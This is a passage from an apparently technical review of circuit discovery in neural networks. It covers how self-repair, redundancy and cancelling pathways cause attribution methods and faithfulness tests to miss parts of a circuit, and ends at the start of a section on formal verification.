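Copy suppression also causes self-repair, because the negative heads respond to what earlier heads predict. Once the name movers are gone, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit by less. This accounted for 39% of the repair by later attention heads. Self-repair on this task involves at least one other kind of head, the backup name movers, which raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. They attend more to a name when the name movers are no longer copying it.

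### Opposition spread over thousands of components

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how strongly components oppose the predicted token in 18 models, six trained by Oskin and twelve by other developers. The method splits the predicted token's logit into contributions from single MLP neurons and single attention channels (the individual numbers in a head's output). Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions, $Q$ the total size of the negative ones and $N = P - Q$ the net. The median ratio of $Q$ to $N$ was 7 across the 18 models and 20 in the model Oskin studied most closely, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small.

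The paper's abstract describes the figure of 7 differently, as the ratio of the opposing mass to the mass "carrying" the token, and Ahmad and colleagues repeat that description. If the opposition is 7 times the net, the support is 8 times the net, so the opposition is about seven eighths as large as the support. In the main model it is about 95% as large. The opposition cannot be seven times the support, because the components would then push the predicted token down overall.

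These totals do not show that pathways from a common source cancel, because they add up thousands of components that may be unrelated, like the head and the neuron at the start of this section. Oskin looked for more targeted opposition in pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. If the model had circuits for rejecting a token, its components should have opposed the losing token unusually strongly. But that token's ratio of opposing to supporting mass, between 0.86 and 0.96 in the six models tested, was within 0.02 of the ratio for another plausible token. Removing the eight components that opposed the losing token most raised its logit by about as much as the same operation did for the other token.

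Most opposition in these models is therefore diffuse and not specific to the rejected token. Oskin looked for single components that switch on to oppose a token, so the test could still miss a head like 10.7 if it spreads its suppression evenly over its 64 channels.

The amount of opposition also affects how large a circuit seems. Oskin ranked the main model's 46,080 components by their contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of a total. The median count was 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the sum of positive contributions, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values. The smallest circuit is the easiest to interpret, but it leaves out the remaining components because their contributions nearly cancel, and they could matter if another prompt disturbed that balance.

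Direct contributions can overstate the effect of an ablation. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that most supported the token, its logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their combined contribution. The other components compensated for the rest, as in earlier studies of self-repair.

Oskin also found signs of overdetermination. At a typical position, a search found eight components that were enough to produce the same token with all the others at that position zeroed. Starting the search from a random set of components usually led to a different sufficient set of similar size. In a fifth of cases, the two sets shared no components.

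### Why cancellation misleads gradients

Cancellation can make a gradient score inaccurate even when ablation still shows an effect. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. A gradient method approximates both effects. If it gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimates are 1 and about −1, and the neuron's score is close to zero.

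Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in attribution patching (AtP), which applies the same gradient estimate as EAP to whole components instead of edges. They use AtP as a first filter, then check the highest-scoring components with real activation patching. This check removes false positives but cannot recover components that the filter ranked too low. Their improved version, AtP*, adds two corrections to reduce these misses.

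The first correction deals with saturated attention. When a head gives almost all its attention to one position, a small change in its scores hardly alters its attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing a whole query or key, the vectors from which the head computes those scores, may still move its attention elsewhere. AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly after each replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes and, in an example from Pythia-12B, found most of the attention components that had been missed.

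The second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the gradient calculation once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combines the results without their signs:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

Here $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimated effect of component $n$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose the indirect effect in the example passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1, while blocking any other layer leaves an estimated effect of 0. The neuron's score rises from 0 to $1/(L-1)$, or about 0.09 in a model with 12 layers, which is still small but may be enough to get the neuron checked.

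Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this in Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that plain AtP had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so other routes had cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Such near-cancellation usually depended on the particular pair of prompts, so GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs, and they recommend leaving it out in that setting.

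AtP* does not solve the problem of complete cancellation. If the neuron's indirect effect were exactly −1, GradDrop would still give it a score of about 0.09, but the neuron would be discarded when activation patching later showed no effect. AtP* estimates a component's individual effect more accurately, but it still relies on the assumption that an important component has one. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching can undervalue components when later layers compensate for their loss.

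### Bounding what the search has missed

Kramár and colleagues also propose a statistical test for important components that AtP* may have ranked too low:

1. Set aside the components with the highest AtP* scores.
2. Noise a random subset of all components, including each one with probability $p$, and record the change in the output. Repeat this many times, with different prompts if there are several.
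3. For each remaining component, subtract the average change when the subset left it out from the average change when the subset included it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Use a t-test to find the smallest value $\theta$ for which the data rule out, at the chosen confidence level, that any remaining component has an effect larger than $\theta$.

One advantage is that every run provides information about all the components at once. But the t-test assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. More importantly, the method assumes that effects are nearly additive, so that noising a subset changes the output by about the sum of the individual effects. If pairs of components interact, Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate for component $n$ has an expected value of

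$$I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n}\sigma_{nn'}$$

where $I(n)$ is the component's own effect and $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra effect of noising $n$ and $n'$ together.

In the AND pair from the four small circuits, removing either input or both has an effect of 1, so $\sigma = -1$ and the estimate is $1-p$. The bound could therefore be too low. In the OR pair, removing one input has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, so the estimate is $p$. Because the random subsets sometimes remove both inputs, the estimate partly reflects redundancy that single ablations miss. With $n$ duplicates, the estimate falls to $p^{\,n-1}$, which is 0.01 for three duplicates and $p = 0.1$.

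Even a correct bound would not rule out redundancy, because it limits only what each missed component does alone. A bound of $\theta = 0.01$ can hold even when missed duplicates together produce the whole behaviour.

### Cancellation inside the softmax

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another source of cancellation within single attention heads. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three positions, and the values it reads there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1, and it stays 1 if a researcher suppresses attention to the first position, because the second position takes over the weight.

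The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $a_j$ the score from which the softmax computes it, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output $z$ rises with $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For the first position, the second position's term is zero because the two positions have equal values, and the third position's term is almost zero because its weight is almost zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report that it occurred in every model and on every input they examined.

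GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) flattens the attention weights only when calculating the gradient. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score is $0.4 \times 0.2 \times (1-0) = 0.08$, so it no longer vanishes. GIM also holds LayerNorm's scale fixed. When the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, the standard calculation counts that input's contribution twice, so GIM halves the gradient there.

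The attention correction in AtP* is meant to predict the effect of changing one key or query, and in this example changing one key has no effect. GIM is meant to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together, which is more useful for finding duplicates. The flattening has no exact derivation, though. Edin and colleagues chose it because it approximated joint ablations well in their experiments.

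GIM achieved the best results to date on the circuit benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues when used in place of ordinary gradients in EAP. However, that benchmark does not test how well a method recovers redundant components. Like EAP, GIM misses any backup head whose output is the same on both prompts.

### Self-repair as the release of opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like copy suppression. On their view, components that seem to step in after an ablation were already counteracting the removed component, and the ablation merely ends the opposition. Removing a component altogether cannot test this, because it compares only two states. They therefore vary a component's signal gradually along their dose scale, from +1 for its normal value to −1 for its value on the opposite prompt. If $m$ is the midpoint between these two values and $\Delta$ is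 the second minus the first, then setting the component to $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

In their main task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters and identified a core of one or two neurons in each. Replacing the core's value with its value on the opposite prompt removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then looked for other neurons and directions in the weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and found 81 that come after the core.

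For each direction $r$, they set the core to a given dose and measured the direction's contribution to the right verdict, $E_r$. To do this, they replaced the direction's value with its value on the opposite prompt, at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

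Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the answer. It can differ between true and false statements, but the slope $\gamma_r$ is the same for both. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. They call a direction with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 directions, 68 followed the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). One counterweight in Gemma lowered the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 after a strong enough reversal of the core.

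The count of 68 includes every direction whose slope was reliably different from zero, so it is weak evidence that the responses follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues provide better evidence by testing doses they left out of the fit. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. As they note, this shows a smooth response but does not exclude other smooth curves. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range, so their result shows that the range between a component's two natural values is short enough for the response to look straight. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off.

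They also tried the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the behavior of the backup heads reported in 2022 was the release of a coupling that was already active.

The evidence comes from two tasks, IOI and a true/false task measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their vocabulary was readable, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, but swapping a value for its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

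### Standing opposition or recruited backups

The rival account is that a backup lies dormant until the primary component fails. Gong and colleagues describe self-repair this way. The linear law does not by itself decide between the two accounts, because a dormant backup can follow it exactly. In the dormant-backup circuit described earlier, the primary component $P$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so at dose $\lambda$ it equals $(1+\lambda)/2$. The backup supplies whatever is missing:

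$$E_D(\lambda) = 1 - P = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\lambda$$

Its slope is negative, so it counts as a counterweight. But in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, it contributes nothing, so it does not oppose the answer. The law excludes only a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold. The next table separates the three possibilities.

| | Standing opponent | Gradual backup | Threshold backup |
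|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact model | Negative | About zero | About zero |
| Response when the primary loses half its signal | Half the full response | Half the full response | All or nothing |
| Response when the primary is stronger than normal | More opposition | None, if it is already off | None |
| Straight line between +1 and −1 | Yes | Yes | No |

On the true/false task, the evidence suggests that many components oppose the right verdict even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues describe one counterweight from each model in detail, and all of these lowered the preference for the right verdict before any intervention. But some of their other directions were inert in the intact model, and "gradual backup" describes these just as well.

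The IOI heads are more mixed. The two negative name movers and head 11.2 all oppose the answer in the intact model by lowering the logit difference. The documented backups, as a group, already raised the logit difference slightly before the ablation and raised it more afterward. That pattern fits recruitment better than the release of opposition, although a negative slope would also describe it. The remaining heads, which did about half of the repair, had opposed the answer as a group before the ablation. Recruitment and the release of opposition therefore each describe a substantial part of this circuit's behavior.

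Some evidence also suggests that backups respond gradually. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction between each head and the rest of the network grew roughly in proportion to the distance, with no sudden jump. However, both this result and the linear law rest on averages over many prompts. If a backup switches on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, the average can still look smooth. Plotting each prompt's response separately would reveal this. Raising the dose above +1 would help separate opponents from backups, but Ahmad and colleagues only lowered the dose from its normal value.

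The distinction matters most to a researcher who wants to find these components without first ablating others. A standing opponent is active in the intact model, so ablating it alone raises the score of the right answer. A search can find it by keeping components with large negative effects as well as helpful ones. Ablating a fully dormant backup alone has no such effect, whether the backup would respond gradually or abruptly to damage elsewhere. Gong and colleagues' proof applies to both kinds of backup.

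The connection between a primary component and a backup may still be visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that later components read. Closer alignment was associated with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This measure could identify candidates without ablation, but it does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it misses influences that pass through other components. Like conditional co-ablation, it also requires the researcher to know the primary component already, so neither method can be used if complete cancellation hides that component too.

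## Whether tests of a finished circuit reveal missing parts

A search can miss duplicates, backups and cancelling routes, and the usual check on the finished circuit, circuit faithfulness, can't reveal the omission. A circuit that contains only input A of the OR pair reproduces the output perfectly without B, and either of the twin circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined would do the same without its twin.

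### What each test can detect

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four ways to test a circuit. The researcher starts from either a clean or a corrupted run, then patches either the circuit or everything outside it. The table applies these four tests, and the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, to circuits with a part missing:

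- **Active duplicate:** the circuit contains A but not B, and each reads the prompt directly.
- **Shared source:** an earlier component feeds both A and B, and the circuit contains that component and A but not B.
- **Dormant backup:** the circuit contains the primary component but not its backup.
- **Cancelling routes:** the circuit contains neither of two routes that offset each other.

| Test | Result if nothing is missing | Active duplicate | Shared source | Dormant backup | Cancelling routes |
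|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Restore the circuit in a corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Knock the circuit out of the full model | Behaviour disappears | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Restore everything outside the circuit in a corrupted run | Behaviour stays absent | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
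| Remove the same part from circuit and model (completeness) | Both change alike | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed |

The top two tests check only that the circuit is sufficient, so they do not reveal parts missing from it. They are also the most common. Miller and colleagues list the main methods of seven earlier studies, and all seven used one of these two tests, although Wang and colleagues also ran their own completeness test.

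Knocking out the circuit reveals B in the plain OR pair, because B still produces the behaviour once A is gone. It fails if the circuit contains a source that B also needs, because removing the circuit then disables B too. The failed search for a backup animacy circuit probably had this weakness. The completeness test avoids it by removing only A from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then fails while the model still succeeds. However, finding the right part to remove is difficult.

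No test in the table detects the cancelling routes. The completeness test only compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts of the circuit from both, and neither route is in the circuit. Prompts on which the routes don't cancel would reveal them.

### Scores that depend on the ablation and the prompts

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues measured 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads at token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable methods. When they ablated connections instead of heads, at the same positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. They find this worrying because Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections, which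 makes ablating connections the closest test of that hypothesis. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and some combinations of methods gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

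The average also hides large differences between prompts. With the original kind of ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit that is too weak on some prompts and too strong on others can look faithful on average while lacking parts that matter for both groups. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the worst case.

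Whether a part counts as missing can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled Tracr model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but compared the results with a reference circuit that included this connection, so none of their three search methods seemed to recover the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues removed the mismatch, adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of components, and found that all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

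Changing the prompts can reveal missing parts that no score on the original prompts would. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) lengthened the IOI prompts so that both names occur twice, for instance by inserting "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives someone a drink. A mechanism that only removes repeated names should fail on these prompts. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72, so the circuit's faithfulness rose from 0.90 to 1.29. It was 2.59 when the prompts included a third "Mary".

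The circuit did better than the model because the test ablates connections that had mattered little on the original prompts. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information from several tokens. In the circuit, they receive it only from the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found the same heads with additional connections from other tokens, so the original circuit had the right heads for these prompts but lacked some of their inputs.

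### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Their three strict tests are:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's performance has no statistical relationship with the full model's.
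- **Minimality:** removing any single edge changes the circuit's performance more than removing an edge from a randomly added path would.

Of the six circuits tested, only the two compiled Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers, and none passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, and a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

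A circuit can fail these tests even if nothing important is missing. One that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test because it never outperforms the model. The independence test is more relevant to redundancy, since a duplicate outside the circuit would keep working after the knock-out and tend to do well on the same prompts as the full model. But slight traces of task information outside the circuit can also cause a failure. A pass is even weaker evidence, because it means only that the test found no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it misses one.

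The minimality test can favour a circuit with a missing part over the complete one. Suppose a circuit contains both inputs, A and B, of an OR pair. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both fail the test. A circuit with only A passes, because removing A destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' version of the test avoids this mistake by removing other components first, but it requires searching for the right ones. Shi and colleagues found that they could delete about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Those edges may include duplicates as well as edges that play no part in the behaviour.

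Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary. But with replacement values from similar prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating the circuit alone. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues later saw the same thing with the IOI heads.) This did not happen with zero ablation. The damage from ablating a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

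### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 1,680 circuits, produced by running four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, came from published studies of language models. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to carry out known computations. Every circuit was the same size as the published or known circuit for its task.

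They scored each circuit on faithfulness and held-out performance. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. Held-out performance was usually how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another set. It was always measured with resample ablation outside the circuit. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with better faithfulness has worse held-out performance. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks for each ablation used to measure faithfulness. The figures in brackets are the average loss in held-out performance, in percentage points, from choosing the more faithful circuit in a misranked pair. Edge-SP learns a mask over edges.

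| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, is not typical, and it is partly due to measuring faithfulness with zero ablation but held-out performance with resample ablation, which uses values from other prompts. When both measures used resample ablation, the average loss was one or two points, or one or two prompts in a test set of 100. Faithfulness is therefore a fairly safe guide when both measures use the same kind of ablation, but a poor one otherwise.

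Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation giving the components inside the circuit unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's values on connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs of a single component, was enough. This suggests that some circuits had lost inputs their components relied on. But with up to 50 attempts per pair, a close ranking has many chances to flip, so the figure of 96 probably overstates the support for this explanation.

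Testing a circuit on held-out data would not reveal a missing duplicate. If components A and B do the same job, a circuit with only A gives the same answers as one with both. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the model's actual mechanism.

### Different circuits for one computation

If several searches return different circuits that all pass the tests, the model may contain several mechanisms, or the searches may have found different descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined this with their 75 Pythia circuits for continuing a repeated sequence. They ran ACDC three times for each kind of prompt, with fresh examples each time. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on test prompts from another run as on those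 from its own run.

Knocking out a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. This rules out a fully separate second circuit, which would have kept working. It does not rule out duplicates downstream of the core of edges that the circuits share. Removing one circuit removes that core too, so any alternative routes that depend on it would stop working, as B does when it shares a source with A.

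Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ: the search is unstable, several subgraphs describe the same mechanism equally well, or the model contains several mechanisms. They conclude that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence for the third. To check that their method can recognise separate mechanisms when these exist, they trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had little overlap, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

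Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits conceals missing connections. The test keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them, so connections missing from the circuit still work and count toward its accuracy. The researchers tested the core of connections common to every kind of prompt. Its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model, when they kept only the core's own connections, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept all outgoing connections of the same components. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points.

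One way to find a stable circuit is to keep the edges that appear in most runs. This is sensible for identifying the common core, but it can discard parts that substitute for one another. For example, if edges A and B are interchangeable and ACDC keeps A in two runs and B in a third, the majority circuit omits B. A researcher looking for duplicates should instead treat every edge found in any run as a candidate and test the candidates together.

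### Counting every possible explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainties of searching by using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

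Starting from candidate algorithms did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions in the same way as the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they started from circuits instead, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem.

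Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation, and it is a different problem from redundancy. Suppose a network has one component that produces the output and six that do nothing. Any circuit that includes the working component is perfect, whichever idle ones it also includes, so the network has $2^6 = 64$ perfect circuits but only one computation. The OR pair has three perfect circuits (A, B, and both together), but it contains two components that can each produce the output alone. The number of perfect circuits therefore doesn't measure redundancy. The number of possible labels is even less relevant, because different labels can describe the same computation by the same neurons.

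Two circuits would be better evidence of redundancy if each kept working in the full model when the researcher disabled the other. Such redundancy makes the explanation harder to identify, because a search can return either circuit. But an explanation can also be non-identifiable in a network with no redundant parts.

### What the benchmarks score

The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, compares search methods rather than individual circuits. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness, $f$, for circuits that contain a growing share $k$ of them. It then computes two scores:

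$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is high if a method finds components that support the behaviour, and CMD is low if the method's circuits closely match the full model at every size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CMD when the goal is to explain the whole algorithm. Researchers still used CMD to compare methods in 2026, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

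Neither score improves when a method finds a duplicate. Suppose one method ranks A first and B second, while another ranks A first and B last. Both reach a faithfulness of 1 as soon as they include A, and stay there, so their scores are identical. CMD can even get worse when a method finds components that oppose the answer. As Edin and colleagues point out, a method that correctly gives such components high absolute scores will include them early, which lowers the faithfulness of its smaller circuits.

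MIB also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, in the style of InterpBench. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks an edge from the known circuit above one from outside it. This score measures recovery directly and can give very different results from faithfulness. Exact patching of single edges had the best CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.28 on recovery, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered from using fewer examples, or from scoring each edge separately when the effects of removing several edges do not add up.

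A recovery score could increase when a method finds duplicates, but only if the known circuit contains them, and compiled test models rarely have the interactions that redundancy produces. None of MIB's circuit scores measures the recovery of redundant parts separately. Geng and colleagues measured agreement with the model's answers on InterpBench, which doesn't measure it either. A suitable benchmark would include duplicates, dormant backups and cancelling routes at known places and count how many of each a method finds. Conmy and colleagues' small transformer with two interchangeable heads shows that models with known redundancy are easy to build.

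### When a sufficient circuit is enough

Many uses of a circuit don't require a complete list of parts. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. They mention a dispute over a method for locating concepts inside networks. Critics said the method might work by activating dormant pathways. Defenders replied in part that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

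This defence is reasonable if the researcher says what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to understand how GPT-2 small can copy the right name learns a lot from one working route, and a smaller circuit is easier to study. CPR suits this purpose. Predictions are safe only on prompts similar to those in the test, as the IOI circuit's scores on the longer sentences show. Researchers may also be able to control a behaviour by strengthening one route without knowing the others. But removing the behaviour requires removing every route that can produce it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, deleting the three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by only about a tenth.

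## What can be proved about a discovered circuit

The tests in the previous section run a circuit on a sample of prompts, and even a good statistical test only extends the result to similar prompts. A proof could cover every input in a range. Researchers might want to prove three different things about a circuit:

- **Agreement:** the circuit gives nearly the same output as the full model on every input in the range.
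- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no surplus parts.
- **Completeness:** nothing relevant lies outside the circuit.

Redundancy does not prevent researchers from proving agreement or minimality. A circuit that contains only one input of the OR pair can have both properties and still be incomplete. The proofs published so far mostly concern agreement and minimality.

### Verifying agreement

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain their proofs with neural network verification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a specified range makes a network produce a specified forbidden output. It computes bounds on the values that each layer can take. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether a forbidden output is possible, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

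Verifiers normally examine one network, but agreement concerns two, the model and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore attach a copy of the circuit to the full model, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A circuit $C$ of a model $G$ is *input-robust* if

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a reference input}$$

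Here $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit, $\alpha$ is a fixed set of replacement values such as zeros, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For images, "within $\varepsilon$" means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

A second property concerns the replacement values. A circuit is *patching-robust* if, for each reference input $x$,

$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar C = h_{\bar C}(z)) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

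where $h_{\bar C}(z)$ stands for the values that the outside components take when the full model processes $z$. This amounts to resample ablation with every input in the range $Z$, instead of a few sampled ones.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and it outputs the XOR of six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and $v_6$ is always 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

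| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ shows why local minimality is weak. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works by itself.

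A greedy search like ACDC goes through the components once and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. Repeating the pass until it deletes nothing guarantees local minimality. A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because $v_1$ alone is faithful but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not.

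Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness at once, if the patching range includes the input range, and if values from different inputs combine freely. Values combine freely if, for any two inputs, some third input produces the first input's values in one part of the network and the second input's values in another part. This condition is hard to meet because the values in one layer determine those in the next, so usually no image produces the first-layer values of one image and the second-layer values of another. The network in their minimality experiment has two hidden layers, so it probably doesn't meet the condition exactly.

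To find the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Listing all the blocking sets takes too long, so they listed only those with up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

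### Results on four image networks

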